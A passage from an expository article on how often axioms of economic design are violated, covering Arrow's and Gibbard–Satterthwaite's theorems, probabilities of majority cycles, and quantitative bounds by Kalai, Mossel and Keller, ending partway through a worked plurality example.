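# How likely axioms of economic design are to be violated: impossibility theorems measured by degree

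## Axioms, impossibility theorems and four ways to grade a violation

Economic design is the study of procedures that turn the wishes of several people into one decision, such as who wins an election, which pupil attends which school, or how heirs divide an estate. Economists and voting theorists judge these procedures by axioms, which are precise statements of properties that a good procedure should have. In this field an axiom is supposed to be obviously desirable, as Endriss and Schmidtlein explain in *What's in an axiom?* (2025), whereas in logic it is supposed to be obviously true. People argue about whether particular axioms are desirable.

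Many of the best-known results in economic design are impossibility theorems, which prove that no procedure has every property on some short list. Such a proof doesn't establish how often the properties conflict or how much harm results. They might conflict in one situation out of a billion, or in half of those that arise in practice. Someone might lose a cent because of the unavoidable failure, or a place at a school. Finding out requires measurement, which can be done in more than one way.

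### Rules and axioms

*The probability of satisfying axioms* (Bardier, 2025) gives definitions broad enough to cover voting, matching and division. An *instance* is one possible input to a procedure, usually a *profile*, which lists every participant's preferences. A *rule* assigns every instance an outcome, such as a winner, a ranking, a matching or an allocation. If three people rank options A, B and C, one profile is ABC, BCA, CAB, where ABC means A is first, B second and C third. If nobody is ever indifferent, each person has six possible rankings, which makes 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles, so a rule amounts to a table of 216 rows with an outcome in each.

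An *axiom* is a requirement on that table. Some axioms can be checked one row at a time. Efficiency, for example, forbids an outcome if some alternative would make someone better off and nobody worse off, so testing it requires only the preferences and the outcome in that row. The economist William Thomson calls such axioms *punctual*. In Bardier's notation, a punctual axiom assigns each instance *i* a set of admissible outcomes, and a rule *f* meets the axiom at *i* if *f(i)* is in that set.

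*Relational* axioms compare rows. Population monotonicity, for example, requires that if a newcomer joins a group and there is no more to share than before, nobody who was already there ends up better off. Showing a violation requires the rule's outcomes for two instances, the group without the newcomer and the group with the newcomer.

### Two theorems

Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 is about rules whose outcome is a ranking made on behalf of the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) states it with five conditions:

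1. The rule accepts every possible profile.
2. The outcome is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group ranking (unanimity).
4. There is no dictator, a person whose strict preferences the group ranking follows at every profile.
5. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA).

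With two or more people and at least three options, no rule meets all five.

Familiar voting rules violate different conditions on the list. Pairwise majority voting ranks one option above another if more people prefer it. At the profile ABC, BCA, CAB, two people out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle and the second condition fails. The Borda count always produces a ranking because it adds up points for places. With four options, a first place earns four points, a second place three, and so on. But it violates IIA. Suppose three voters submit the rankings ABCD, BACD and BACD. B gets 11 points and A gets 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, B drops to 9 points and A still has 10, so A now ranks above B even though no voter has changed their ranking of A against B.

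The first voter in that example also gains by lying if their real ranking is ABCD, because the false ballot replaces a winner they like less with the one they like best. The philosophers Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured in 1961 that every reasonable voting rule has this weakness, and Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved it. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if a rule always picks a single winner and at least three options can win under it, then either it is a dictatorship or some voter, at some profile, gains by misreporting. A rule is *strategy-proof* if no voter can ever gain this way. Endriss and Schmidtlein regard the theorem's other two axioms, that every option can win and that there is no dictator, as very weak, so strategy-proofness is the natural one to give up if one must go.

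In the classical sense, a rule satisfies an axiom only if it does so at every instance, so one counterexample is enough to violate it. Impossibility proofs use this by constructing a single situation in which the axioms conflict. *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (Xia, 2020) gives a short proof of this kind. Its three axioms require a voting rule to always name one winner, treat all voters alike and treat all options alike. Suppose there are two voters, one preferring *a* to *b* and the other *b* to *a*, and the rule picks *a*. If the names of the two options are swapped throughout, the winner must become *b*, because the rule treats options alike. But the renamed profile still contains one vote each way, so the winner must still be *a*, because the rule treats voters alike. No such rule can therefore exist. The proof depends on a tie. With two options and an odd number of voters,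 majority voting satisfies all three axioms at every profile.

### Restricting the domain

Theorists have usually responded to an impossibility by keeping the axioms and shrinking the set of profiles, which they call the domain. *On the axiomatic method and its recent applications to game theory* (Thomson 2001) set out the research programme to which this response belongs. In an interview with Chun and Chambers (2021), published as *William Thomson*, Thomson described the programme's goal as tracing, for each class of problems, the boundary between lists of properties that a rule can combine and lists that it cannot. On this view an impossibility theorem is useful because it fixes a point on an exact boundary without any guess about how common particular preferences are. The designer can then look for a neighbouring class of problems in which a rule can combine the properties.

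The assumption that people might prefer anything at all is often too broad. Arrow conceded that if people value an outcome only for their own consumption, a rule need not handle any other type of preference. Thomson, discussing abstract social choice theory's reputation for negative results, argues that concrete allocation problems have structure that limits preferences, which makes lists of axioms more likely to be compatible.

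Single-peaked preferences are the standard example of a restriction that avoids Arrow's impossibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates them with three bears deciding how hot their shared porridge should be. Papa ranks the options hot, warm, cold; Mama ranks them cold, warm, hot; and Baby ranks them warm, hot, cold. Each bear has a favourite point on the temperature scale and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when all preferences have this shape along one common scale and the number of voters is odd, pairwise majorities never cycle. The top option in the majority ranking is the median voter's favourite, here Baby's warm porridge. Majority voting then meets all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain, provided the profiles vary enough that no one bear is always the median.

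Choosing the median favourite is also strategy-proof, because a voter who misreports can shift the median only away from their own favourite. Papa wants porridge hotter than warm, but the median stays at warm whether he names hot or warm. If he names cold, the bears eat cold porridge, which he likes least.

Moulin (2017), in *One-dimensional mechanism design*, extended this well beyond voting. If each person has single-peaked preferences over a single quantity of their own, and the feasible combinations form a closed convex set (any mixture of two feasible combinations is also feasible), then there is always a rule that is efficient, fair and immune to misreporting, even by groups acting together. For example, suppose three workers must share exactly 12 hours of work and would ideally do 2, 5 and 8. Uniform rationing sets a common cap that brings the total to 12. Here the cap is 5, so the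 workers do 2, 5 and 5 hours. The third worker cannot get more by asking for 9 or 10, because a request above the cap has no effect. Moulin's 2019 survey, *Fair Division in the Internet Age*, called a simple preference domain key both to putting a division rule into practice and to finding one with strong properties at all.

This is a strong case, because where the restriction holds there are no violations, and measurement cannot improve on that. But the cycle can return when just one of the three bears departs from the common scale. If Baby now ranks warm, cold, hot, which is still single-peaked, and Mama ranks cold, hot, warm, which is not, majorities prefer hot to warm, warm to cold and cold to hot. The escape is also limited when people consume two or more goods, where Moulin himself records the general experience that a strategy-proof rule is inefficient, grossly unfair, or both. Bardier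 objects that a domain restriction keeps the all-or-nothing test. Readers must decide for themselves whether the restriction is plausible in their case, and if it is only nearly true, they learn nothing about how far the rule will fall short.

### Four grades of failure

The alternative is to keep the broad domain and grade the violations. Suppose four rules, W to Z, divide money among a group of people, and only six situations can arise. The axiom requires that everyone receive at least a guaranteed minimum. The figures are invented.

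| Rule | Fails in situations | Largest shortfall | Chance of failure, all six equally likely | Chance of failure, situation 3 half the time | Higher of the two chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | €40 | 17% | 10% | 17% |
| X | 1, 2 | €10 | 33% | 20% | 33% |
| Y | 3 | €5 | 17% | 50% | 50% |
| Z | 2, 4, 5, 6 | €2 | 67% | 40% | 67% |

**Inclusion** needs the fewest assumptions. It ranks one rule above another if the first fails only in situations where the second also fails, and the second fails in at least one other situation. This requires no estimate of how likely a situation is or how much a failure matters, but it leaves most pairs of rules unranked. Of the six pairs among the four rules, inclusion ranks only one, W above X. It cannot rank Y against Z, though Y fails in one situation and Z in four, because Z succeeds in the situation where Y fails. Bardier says the criterion gives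 "a very partial ranking of rules", although he cites several works in which it yields interesting comparisons.

**The size of a violation** is how far an outcome departs from what the axiom requires. Ranked by largest shortfall, the order in the table from best to worst is Z, Y, X, W. This reverses the order of X and W, the one pair that inclusion could rank, because W fails in fewer places than X but by more. Theorists often build size into the axiom itself through a parameter. "Nobody gains by misreporting" becomes "nobody gains more than a given amount", and the smallest amount for which the statement holds is the grade. This number has a concrete meaning for the people affected, but it applies to only one axiom in one model. Bardier points out that two such parameters usually don't show how far a rule meets both axioms together. There is also no obvious way to convert euros of shortfall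 into places lost in a ranking.

**Probability under one distribution** is the grade Bardier adopts. Given a probability distribution over instances, the *degree of satisfaction* of an axiom is the probability that the rule meets it. For a set of axioms, it is the probability that the rule meets all of them at once. The degree is between 0 and 1 for every axiom, which lets Bardier score rules on several axioms together. Probability never contradicts inclusion. For example, W fails no more often than X under any distribution. Probability also ranks the pairs that inclusion leaves unranked, but the ranking depends on the distribution. Y is far better than Z if all six situations are equally likely, but Z is better if situation 3 arises half the time and the other five are equally likely.

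Relational axioms need extra care here because most pairs of instances are unrelated. To test population monotonicity, for example, a researcher might draw one instance with three people, then separately draw another with the same three and a newcomer. If each person has one of six equally likely preferences, the chance that the original three have the same preferences in both is 1 in 216. The axiom requires nothing for the other 215 pairs in 216, so a rule that broke it at every opportunity would still score 99.5 per cent. A researcher can avoid this *vacuous satisfaction* by drawing only related pairs, or by counting an instance as a failure if the rule breaks the axiom between it and any related instance. Xia defines anonymity, the equal treatment of voters, in the second way, so it holds at a profile only if every reshuffling of the same ballots gives the same winner. The two methods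 can produce very different figures for the same rule. If exactly one false ballot at a profile would benefit the voter who cast it, a randomly chosen voter with a randomly chosen lie will nearly always gain nothing, yet the profile counts as manipulable.

**Probability under the worst distribution in a set** guards against choosing a convenient distribution. An adversary picks a probability distribution for each voter from a permitted set, each voter's ranking is then drawn independently, and the grade is the lowest probability of satisfaction the adversary can produce. In the table, if either of the two distributions might be the true one, the cautious figure is in the last column, where Y falls from a tie for first place to third. If only one distribution is permitted, this grade is the same as the previous one. If the adversary can fix every ballot with certainty, it is the same as the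 classical test, and a single counterexample reduces the grade to zero. Xia borrowed the idea from computer science, where it is called smoothed analysis; another term is *semi-random analysis*.

The tie in Xia's proof shows how the last two grades can differ. Suppose 100 voters choose between two options. If each decides by a fair coin, the probability of an exact tie is 8.0 per cent. If each has a 60 per cent chance of preferring *a*, it is 1.0 per cent. An adversary who can set each voter's chance between 40 and 60 per cent will put fifty voters at 40 and fifty at 60, which raises the probability of a tie to 8.1 per cent. This impossibility therefore looks rare when the electorate leans one way, but a guarantee that covers all the permitted electorates must allow for a tie in about one election in twelve.

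### Models of preferences

Both kinds of probability depend on a model of how preferences arise, and researchers mostly use a few standard ones. The *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (2024) found that nearly three quarters of the papers on ranked ballots in its survey used at least one of them. The most common, used in more than half the papers, is *impartial culture*, in which each voter independently draws a ranking uniformly at random. Guilbaud first used it in 1952 to study the probability of majority cycles. Hardly anyone thinks it is realistic, and researchers still use it mainly as a common benchmark.

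*Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) defines *impartial anonymous culture* as the model in which every "voting situation", meaning a count of how many voters hold each ranking, is equally likely. With 100 voters and two options there are 101 such counts, one of which is a tie, so the probability of a tie is 1.0 per cent, compared with 8.0 per cent under impartial culture. The gap is this wide because there are only two options. The two models become very similar with more than a few options, according to the *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice*.

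The remaining models build in some resemblance between voters. In the *Mallows model*, the probability of a ranking is proportional to φ raised to the number of pairs of options on which it disagrees with a central ranking. At φ = 0 all votes are identical, and at φ = 1 the model is impartial culture. At φ = 0.5, a ranking that disagrees on two pairs is a quarter as likely as the central one. In the *urn model*, votes are drawn from an urn that starts with one copy of each possible ranking. After each draw the ranking is put back with extra copies, so later voters tend to repeat earlier ones. With no extra copies this is impartial culture, and with exactly one it is impartial anonymous culture. In a *Euclidean model*, voters and options are points in space, and each voter ranks the options from nearest to farthest. If the space is a line, every profile is single-peaked, so with an odd number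 of voters pairwise majorities cycle with probability zero, whereas under impartial culture every profile can occur, including cyclic ones.

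## Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem: how often a group ranking must be inconsistent

The profile ABC, BCA, CAB, in which pairwise majorities form a cycle, is an example of Condorcet's paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Of the 216 profiles that three voters can form over three options, twelve produce a cycle, so the probability of a cycle under impartial culture is 5.6 per cent. The table lists all twelve, with the rankings of voters 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

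| Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A | Majorities prefer A to C, C to B and B to A |
|---|---|
| ABC, BCA, CAB | ACB, CBA, BAC |
| ABC, CAB, BCA | ACB, BAC, CBA |
| BCA, ABC, CAB | CBA, ACB, BAC |
| BCA, CAB, ABC | CBA, BAC, ACB |
| CAB, ABC, BCA | BAC, ACB, CBA |
| CAB, BCA, ABC | BAC, CBA, ACB |

No other combinations of the three voters' rankings produce a cycle. Each majority in the left-hand cycle needs at least two supporters, so the voters must hold at least six pairwise preferences in the cycle's direction between them. Each voter can hold at most two, because preferring A to B, B to C and C to A is not a ranking. Each voter therefore agrees with the cycle on exactly two pairs and dissents on one, and the three dissents fall on different pairs. The dissents can be divided among the voters in six ways, and the opposite cycle gives six more.

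### More voters and more options

Under impartial culture, majority cycles become more common as the electorate grows. Their probability is 8.69 per cent with 101 voters and tends to 8.77 per cent. Guilbaud stated this limit in 1952, and O'Donnell (2008), in *Some Topics in Analysis of Boolean Functions*, credits Garman and Kamien with the first proof. Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, derives it from the central limit theorem. With many voters, the three majority margins (A over B, B over C and C over A) behave like normally distributed variables with a correlation of −1/3 between any two of them. A cycle occurs when all three margins have the same sign, which has probability 1 − 3·arccos(−1/3)/(2π), or about 0.088.

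Under impartial anonymous culture the limit is lower, at 6.25 per cent. Cycles are far more common than under either model if each voter draws at random from only the three rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Each majority in the cycle then has the support of two thirds of the electorate on average, so a large electorate almost always produces a cycle.

Adding options makes it much more likely that there is no *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes. The next figures give this probability in simulations of 25 voters under impartial culture.

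| Options | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Condorcet winner | 8.4% | 16.6% | 24.2% | 35.7% | 47.5% |

With four or more options, a consistent ranking of all of them is less likely than a Condorcet winner, because one option can beat all the rest while three others form a cycle below it. If the number of voters stays fixed and the number of options grows, the chance of a Condorcet winner tends to zero. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) finds that, for three voters, this chance falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of options, so four times as many options halve it.

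Livson and Prokopenko proved in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) that any rule meeting all of Arrow's conditions except consistency produces, for at least one profile, a cycle that runs through every option. Such a cycle gives no information about which options belong near the top. The proof does not establish how likely that profile is.

### Cycles in recorded elections

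A summary of 37 studies, covering 265 elections large and small, found 25 cycles, or 9.4 per cent. This is close to the impartial-culture figure, but researchers are more likely to write up an election that has a cycle, which would inflate the rate. Systematic collections give much lower rates. Cycles occur in 0.7 per cent of 883 three-candidate contests taken from ranked ballots of the Electoral Reform Society, each with between 350 and 1,957 voters. A similar analysis of American National Election Studies surveys from 1970 to 2004 gives 0.4 per cent.

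In real polls, cycles become rarer as the number of voters grows, whereas under impartial culture they become more common. Andrew Myers, who runs the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, found cycles in 17 per cent of its non-political polls with at least 10 votes, 2.1 per cent of those with at least 100 and 1.2 per cent of those with at least 300. A Euclidean model shows the same decline, with the probability of a cycle falling from about 5 per cent with 100 voters to 0.5 per cent with 1,000 and 0.06 per cent with 10,000.

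Majority cycles do occur in public elections. *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem* (2020) mentions one among three candidates for prime minister of Denmark. A database of 189 ranked-ballot elections in the United States between 2004 and 2022 contains one, from a 2021 Minneapolis city council race. Another occurred in a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, where one of the three majorities was 11,370 to 11,322.

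Theory would predict narrow margins. Hązła, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections*, studied random electorates in which every pairwise vote is nearly tied. With three options, all eight combinations of pairwise results then become equally likely. Two of the eight are cycles, so the probability of a cycle rises to 25 per cent. In most large elections, however, at least one pair is not close.

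### Kalai's formula

All these figures are for majority rule. Arrow's theorem covers every rule that satisfies IIA, and some other rule might produce far fewer cycles. Kalai (2002), in *A Fourier-theoretic perspective on the Condorcet paradox and Arrow's theorem*, found a formula that makes it tractable to study how rare cycles can be when no voter is close to being a dictator. The rule must satisfy IIA at every profile, but the group's pairwise verdicts may form a cycle.

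The derivation first records each voter's ranking as three signs. Let *xᵢ* be +1 if voter *i* prefers A to B and −1 otherwise, and define *yᵢ* the same way for B against C and *zᵢ* for C against A. The ranking ABC becomes (+, +, −). The six possible rankings correspond to the six triples whose signs are not all equal. The other two triples, (+, +, +) and (−, −, −), are the cycles.

By IIA, the group's verdict on A against B depends only on the list of signs *x* = (*x₁*, …, *xₙ*). Suppose the rule applies the same function *f* to all three pairs, and that *f* is *balanced*, which means that +1 and −1 are equally likely when voters draw their rankings uniformly. The verdicts are then *f(x)*, *f(y)* and *f(z)*, and there is a cycle exactly when all three are equal. For any three signs *a*, *b* and *c*, the expression (1 + *ab* + *bc* + *ca*)/4 equals 1 if they are all the same and 0 if they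 are not. Averaging it over all profiles gives the probability of a cycle, and by symmetry the three products have the same average:

P(cycle) = 1/4 + 3/4 × (average of *f(x)f(y)*)

A voter's signs *xᵢ* on A against B and *yᵢ* on B against C agree in two of the six rankings, ABC and CBA, and differ in the other four. The average of *xᵢyᵢ* is therefore 2/6 − 4/6 = −1/3.

Now write *f* as a polynomial in which each term is a coefficient times the product of the signs of some set of voters. This is its Fourier expansion. For a majority of three voters it is

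*f(x)* = ½*x₁* + ½*x₂* + ½*x₃* − ½*x₁x₂x₃*

as one can check by trying the eight combinations of signs. When *f(x)* is multiplied by *f(y)* and averaged, terms for two different sets of voters cancel, because some voter belongs to only one of the sets and that voter's sign averages to zero. A set of *k* voters paired with itself contributes its squared coefficient times (−1/3)^*k*. Let *W_k* be the sum of the squared coefficients over all sets of *k* voters. Then

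P(cycle) = 1/4 − *W₁*/4 + *W₂*/12 − *W₃*/36 + *W₄*/108 − …

The weights add up to 1, because *f(x)*² is always 1, and *W₀* is zero because *f* is balanced.

A dictatorship has *f(x)* = *x₁*, so *W₁* = 1 and the probability is 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, as it should be. For a majority of three voters, *W₁* = 3/4 and *W₃* = 1/4, so the formula gives 1/4 − 3/16 − 1/144 = 1/18, which matches the 12 in 216 in the table. As the electorate grows, *W₁* for majority rule tends to 2/π, or about 0.64. The first two terms then give 9.1 per cent, and the remaining terms lower the total to 8.8 per cent.

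Arrow's theorem for balanced rules follows almost at once. The term in *W₁* has the largest negative coefficient, so the probability can be zero only if all the weight is in *W₁*, which makes *f* a sum of terms *cᵢxᵢ*. Reversing voter *i*'s sign changes that sum by 2|*cᵢ*|. Since *f* takes only the values +1 and −1, the change must be 0 or 2, so each *cᵢ* is 0, 1 or −1. The squares add up to 1, so exactly one voter affects the outcome. That voter is either a dictator or an inverse dictator, meaning that the group reverses their every preference.

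Unlike the usual proofs, this argument still works when cycles are rare rather than impossible. Weight outside *W₁* lowers the probability of a cycle most when it is in *W₃*, so that probability is at least (1 − *W₁*) × 2/9. If cycles are rare, *W₁* must therefore be close to 1, and a theorem of Friedgut, Kalai and Naor then shows that *f* nearly coincides with a dictator or an inverse dictator. With the constants that O'Donnell reports, a cycle probability of 0.1 per cent means that the group's ranking of any pair matches one voter's ranking, or its reverse, about 99.8 per cent of the time.

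If no voter has a special position, a balanced rule can hardly do better than majority rule at avoiding cycles. According to Keller (2009), in *On The Probability of a Rational Outcome for Generalized Social Welfare Functions*, Kalai proved that the cycle probability for such a rule is at least 8.08 per cent. The condition on voters is weak enough that an electoral college with equal states meets it. A later theorem, "Majority Is Stablest", closed the gap between Kalai's bound and majority rule's 8.8 per cent. It shows that if each voter has only a tiny chance of deciding a pairwise vote, no rule of this kind can beat majority rule by more than a vanishing amount. Keller also proved that cycles occur at most 25 per cent of the time if the rule is balanced and an extra supporter never hurts an option.

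### Rules that are not balanced

Balance is a strong assumption. Arrow requires just unanimity and the absence of a dictator, and for rules that meet only those conditions, his theorem guarantees only that at least one profile produces a cycle. With *n* voters and three options there are 6ⁿ equally likely profiles, so the probability of a cycle is at least 6^(−*n*). That is 1 in 216 for three voters and about 10^(−78) for 100 voters. Mossel (2009) concedes in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* that, with a probability this small, one could fairly say that Arrow's theorem does not hold in practice.

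Some rules have a probability of producing a cycle that is close to zero. One such rule follows the fixed ranking BCA and departs from it on a pair only if every voter disagrees with it on that pair. This rule satisfies IIA, respects unanimity and has no dictator. A cycle arises only if everyone prefers A to B while the voters are divided on the other two pairs, and with 20 voters the probability is about one in a million. *Classification aggregation* (Filmus, 2026) uses the same construction in a related problem to show that unanimity alone cannot rule out nearly constant rules. Nobody would want to use this rule, because it ignores the voters in all but a handful of cases. It still meets Arrow's conditions because unanimity constrains the result only where all voters agree.

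A quantitative theorem therefore has to measure distance from constant rules as well as from dictators. Mossel first worked out which rules satisfy IIA and never produce a cycle. With three options, there are two types. One copies or reverses a single voter's ranking. The other always puts a particular option at the top, or always at the bottom, and decides between the remaining two in any way. Mossel regards all these rules as undesirable.

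The theorem involves two numbers. The distance ε is the share of profiles at which a rule's output differs from that of the nearest rule on Mossel's list. The other number, δ, is a probability of cycles. For three options, if a rule satisfies IIA and cycles with probability at most

δ = exp(−*C*/ε²¹)

then it lies within ε of a rule on the list. Here *C* is a fixed positive constant. Put the other way round, any rule that satisfies IIA and is further than ε from everything on the list must cycle with probability greater than δ. The number of voters appears nowhere in the expression, so a designer cannot make cycles vanish by enlarging the electorate while staying a fixed distance from every dictator and from every rule with a permanent winner or loser.

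### How the proof works

Mossel's proof depends on the *influence* of a voter on a pair of options, which is the probability that the voter's preference decides how the group ranks the pair when everyone votes at random. The proof has separate cases depending on which voters have influence on which pairs.

Suppose voter 1 has influence on A against B, and voter 2 has influence on B against C, in a situation where each could tip their own pair. Let voter 1's preferences on the other two pairs point in opposite directions around the circle from A to B to C and back to A, so that voter 1 can rank A and B either way and still have a consistent ranking. Let voter 2's preferences on the pairs other than B against C also point in opposite directions, so that voter 2 can rank B and C either way. The group's ranking of C against A is now fixed. Voter 1 can tip A against B to point the same way around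 the circle, and voter 2 can do the same with B against C, which creates a cycle.

Salvador Barberà had used this idea to prove Arrow's theorem. Mossel added a proof that the situation isn't too rare. The signs on A against B and B against C are negatively correlated, so the cases where voter 1 matters might in principle never overlap with those where voter 2 does. Christer Borell's "reverse hypercontractive" inequality rules this out, because it implies that if both events have a reasonable probability, so does their combination. At least one of the two voters' 36 possible pairs of rankings gives the cycle, so the last step lowers the probability by at most a factor of 36.

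If no voter has much influence on any pairwise verdict, the verdicts behave like functions of normally distributed variables, as they do under majority rule with many voters. Cycles then have a probability bounded away from zero unless some option is nearly always at the top or the bottom. In the remaining case, one voter has influence on several pairs and everyone else has little. Mossel splits the profiles according to that voter's six possible rankings and applies the previous argument to each group. Either cycles again have a probability bounded away from zero, or that voter is a near-dictator. The theorem for *k* options follows by taking them three at a time, with ε replaced by ε/*k*².

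### Keller's bound and the size of the constant

Mossel's bound is tiny, with an exponent of −*C* × 10²¹ at ε = 0.1. Keller's *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (2010) improved the bound to δ = *C*ε³ for three options, with a different constant *C*, and showed that the exponent 3 cannot be lowered.

An example shows where the power comes from. Suppose a rule always ranks B above A. It ranks B above C unless an unusually large majority prefers C, and C above A unless an unusually large majority prefers A, with thresholds set so that each exception has probability ε. A cycle requires both exceptions. If they were independent, its probability would be ε², but a voter who prefers C to B prefers A to C only a third of the time, so each exception makes the other less likely. The probability is about ε³, apart from a logarithmic factor. If the exceptions require unanimity,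 the rule cycles only when everybody ranks ACB, which has probability 6^(−*n*), matching Arrow's bound.

The guarantee for unbalanced rules is much weaker than Kalai's for balanced ones, where the cycle probability is at least proportional to the distance from a dictator. Keller had already shown in 2009 that no such proportional bound can hold in general. Much of the difference comes from rules whose verdicts on two pairs are nearly fixed. If the verdict on every pair is at least ε away from both a constant verdict and a single voter's preference, Keller's lower bound on the cycle probability scales as ε raised to a power that approaches 9/8 as ε shrinks.

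Keller's proof gives the figure ε³/50,000 only for rules within 2^(−500,003) of Mossel's list. For rules farther away, which include any that someone would think of using, the proof relies on Mossel's theorem and yields a positive constant far too small to have practical meaning. Keller describes the constant as extremely low and probably far from the best possible.

A second bound of Mossel's depends on the number of voters but has ordinary constants. For 100 voters and three options, it implies that a rule which differs from everything on the list at more than 9 per cent of profiles must cycle with probability at least 3 × 10^(−17). This is far larger than 10^(−78) but still too small to matter in a real election. The 8 to 9 per cent for balanced rules without powerful voters could matter. For unbalanced rules, the theorems establish that the impossibility survives under uniform random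 votes, but not how large the probability of a cycle is in practice.

More recent work covers a wider range of distributions but has not improved the bound for uniform votes. Alekseev and Filmus (2025), in *Approximate Polymorphisms of Predicates*, describe Keller's dependence on ε in that case as optimal. Their own theorem covers any distribution that gives every ranking a positive probability, provided voters draw from it independently. However, their δ shrinks extremely fast as ε falls, like one over a tower of exponentials. In 2026, Filmus extended the approach to groups that sort objects into categories, again with a guarantee that does not weaken as the group grows.

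### Electorates that lean

The exemption for nearly constant rules matters a good deal when votes are not uniform. Suppose each voter independently holds the ranking ABC with probability 25 per cent and each of the other five rankings with probability 15 per cent. A voter then prefers A to B with probability 55 per cent, and likewise B to C and A to C. With 1,001 voters, this slight lean is enough to bring the probability of a majority cycle below 0.1 per cent, roughly a hundredth of the figure under impartial culture.

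This does not contradict the theorem, because distance from a constant rule depends on which profiles are likely. In this electorate majority rule returns ABC nearly every time, so it is close to the rule that always returns ABC. That closeness is harmless, since majority rule, unlike the constant rule, would respond if opinion changed. The quantitative impossibility matters most when opinion is evenly balanced, which fits the recorded cycles. Xia's semi-random analysis examines how far an adversary can push an electorate towards such a balance.

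Correlation between voters can also make cycles rare. *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem* studies voters who influence one another, using a model from statistical physics. When the influence is weak, every rule satisfying the axioms produces cycles with non-negligible probability. Above a critical strength, the probability of a cycle under pairwise majority becomes exponentially small in the number of voters.

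Under uniform votes, relaxing IIA slightly instead of consistency doesn't easily avoid Arrow's impossibility. Mossel and Tamuz (2009), in *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem*, note that a rule that always returns a ranking and satisfies IIA at a large share of profiles must agree with a dictatorial rule at a large share of them. Familiar rules such as the Borda count are far from satisfying IIA that often, and they violate it often enough that the violations can be measured profile by profile, as *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (2025) proposes.

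### Counting pairs, triples and domains

In *t or 1 − t. That Is the Trade-Off* (1993) and related articles, Donald Campbell and Jerry Kelly measured the conflict by counting options and pairs of options. If we relax unanimity but keep IIA and consistency at every profile, then the less one voter dictates, the more pairs the rule must rank without regard to anyone's preferences.

Mossel's list, extended to any number of options, shows why. A rule that satisfies IIA and never cycles sorts the options into blocks and always ranks one block above the next. Within a block of three or more, the group ranking is always one voter's ranking or its reverse. If no block contains more than a fraction *t* of the options, each option shares a block with at most a fraction *t* of the others. At least a fraction 1 − *t* of all pairs therefore have their two options in different blocks, and no vote can change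 their order. With twelve options in four blocks of three, four different voters can each dictate one block, but 54 of the 66 pairs are fixed in advance. Spreading power among several dictators therefore makes the rule less responsive to everyone. This count has the advantage over the probabilistic theorems that it needs no assumption about how people vote, but it gives a pair that nobody cares about the same weight as any other.

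If a rule satisfies IIA and unanimity but not consistency, triples of options are the natural unit for measuring the violation. Arrow's theorem applies to each triple separately, so a triple is free of cycles at every profile only if one voter dictates it. The share of triples guaranteed to be consistent therefore cannot exceed the share that have a dictator.

In *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* (2008), Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin compared voting rules by the domains on which they work well. A rule works well on a domain if it respects unanimity, treats voters alike, treats options alike, satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and gives a definite outcome except in rare ties. Majority rule works well on any domain that does not contain three rankings that order some three options as ABC, BCA and CAB. They proved that if any rule works well on a domain, majority rule does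 too. They also proved that if another rule disagrees with majority rule, apart from ties, on a domain where majority rule works well, then there is some domain on which majority rule works well and the other rule does not.

The Borda count, by contrast, violates IIA even when all preferences are single-peaked. If A, B and C lie on a line in that order, and three voters rank them ABC and two rank them BCA, B gets 12 points and A gets 11. If the two voters then move C to the bottom, giving the single-peaked ranking BAC, A rises to 13 points and overtakes B. Majority rule puts A above B by three votes to two both times.

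## Arrow's conditions in recorded and simulated elections

Unlike pairwise majority voting, the procedures that most electorates use always return a result, but they violate IIA. To measure an IIA violation, researchers have to choose which other ballots to compare with the real ones, and they have done this in two ways that give very different figures.

### Scoring a single election

*Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* scores a rule on one profile at a time, which requires no model of how people vote. The first score, σ_IIA, measures how stable the group ranking is when a candidate drops out. Delete one candidate from every ballot and run the rule again. Under IIA, the new ranking would be the old one with that candidate struck out. The departure from this is the number of swaps between neighbours needed to turn one ranking into the other. Do the same for each of the *m* candidates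 and add up the swaps:

σ_IIA = 1 − (total swaps) / (*m* × (*m* − 1)(*m* − 2)/2)

The denominator is the largest possible total, because each removal leaves *m* − 1 candidates and reversing their order takes (*m* − 1)(*m* − 2)/2 swaps. A score of 0.9 means that removing a candidate causes, on average, a tenth of the swaps needed to reverse the order of the rest.

The second score, σ_U, extends unanimity to majorities, because in most real elections every rule satisfies the classical axiom vacuously. For each pair, find the share of voters who agree with the order in the group ranking, counting a voter who ranked neither candidate as half in agreement. Let *M* be the smallest of these shares. Then

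σ_U = *M*/(1 − *M*) if *M* is below ½, and 1 otherwise.

The score is 0 if the group ranking reverses a unanimous preference, and 1 if it respects every majority preference.

Suppose 42 voters rank three candidates ABC, 30 rank them BAC and 28 rank them CBA. Plurality voting ranks candidates by their number of first-place votes, so the result is A, B, C.

| Candidate removed | New count | New order | Old order of the same two | Swaps |
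|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B 72, C 28 | B, C | B, C | 0 |
| B | A 72, C 28 | A, C | A, C | 0 |
| C | B 58, A 42 | B, A | A, B | 1 |

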